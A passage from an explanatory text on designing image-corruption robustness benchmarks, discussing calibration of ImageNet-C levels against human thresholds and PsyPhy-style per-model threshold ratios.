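The two approaches can share an axis, however. A human threshold is a corruption strength, so if strength is set by visibility range, the threshold is a distance. The engineer can then set the levels at round numbers of metres and mark on the same scale where people reach 75% and 50% correct. This doesn't work for ImageNet-C's fog, whose thickness and texture settings have no physical units.

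An established standard also has value, even if its levels are arbitrary. Researchers have tested models on ImageNet-C since 2019, and changing the levels would make new scores impossible to compare with old ones. A designer could avoid this by keeping the existing images and measuring how well people do on them. If 20 observers each named 20 photographs in each of the 75 combinations of corruption and level, the 30,000 trials would take 37.5 hours and cost €450 at the rates used in the calibration budget, excluding warm-up and breaks. If thresholds vary by 20% between people, the human score for noise would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points at levels where people are correct about 50% of the time.

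Readers could then see human accuracy next to every model score and ignore conditions in which people recognise almost nothing, although this wouldn't make level 3 fog as hard as level 3 noise. For ImageNet-C itself, adding human accuracy is probably a better use of effort than creating a new set of levels. A new benchmark doesn't have to stay comparable with old scores, so its designer should calibrate the levels from the start.

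### Giving each model its own threshold

A benchmark can also measure each model the way psychophysicists measure people, without fixed levels. PsyPhy, an evaluation framework by RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, does this by plotting a neural network's performance against the strength of a change to the image. One can then read each model's threshold from its curve.

Suppose a model names half of the objects correctly at a noise strength of 0.52, while the human threshold is 0.346. The model's score would be the ratio of the two, 1.5, meaning that it tolerates one and a half times as much noise as people do. A model with a threshold of 0.26 would score 0.75. The ratio has no fixed upper limit, so it can still distinguish between models that are well above human performance. It also has the same meaning for every corruption whose parameter starts at zero and measures the amount of damage.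 For JPEG quality, where lower numbers mean more damage, the designer would first have to choose a different scale.

A model's threshold is easy to measure because the model doesn't get tired or remember the photographs. A program can test it on 4,000 photographs at one noise strength, move halfway towards a milder or harsher strength depending on the result, and repeat. On a scale from 0.03 to 1.02, about seven rounds narrow the threshold to within 5%. Seven rounds use 28,000 images per corruption, compared with 250,000 per corruption in ImageNet-C.

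A single threshold doesn't show the shape of the accuracy curve, so the benchmark should report at least two, for example at 75% and 50% correct. Some models won't have a threshold for every corruption. One may be less than 75% correct on clean photographs. Another may remain above 50% at the strongest possible brightness, in which case the benchmark can report only that the threshold is beyond the end of the scale. The search by halves also assumes that accuracy falls steadily as the corruption gets stronger. This assumption can be checked with a coarse sweep of the whole scale.

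An error in the human measurement changes the ratios but not the order of the models on that corruption. If the human noise threshold is 5% too high, every model's noise ratio is about 5% too low. The order in an overall score also stays the same if the benchmark takes the geometric mean of the ratios and every model has a threshold for every corruption. With an arithmetic mean, the error would change how much noise counts relative to the other corruptions, just as the choice of AlexNet as the baseline does in ImageNet-C's score.
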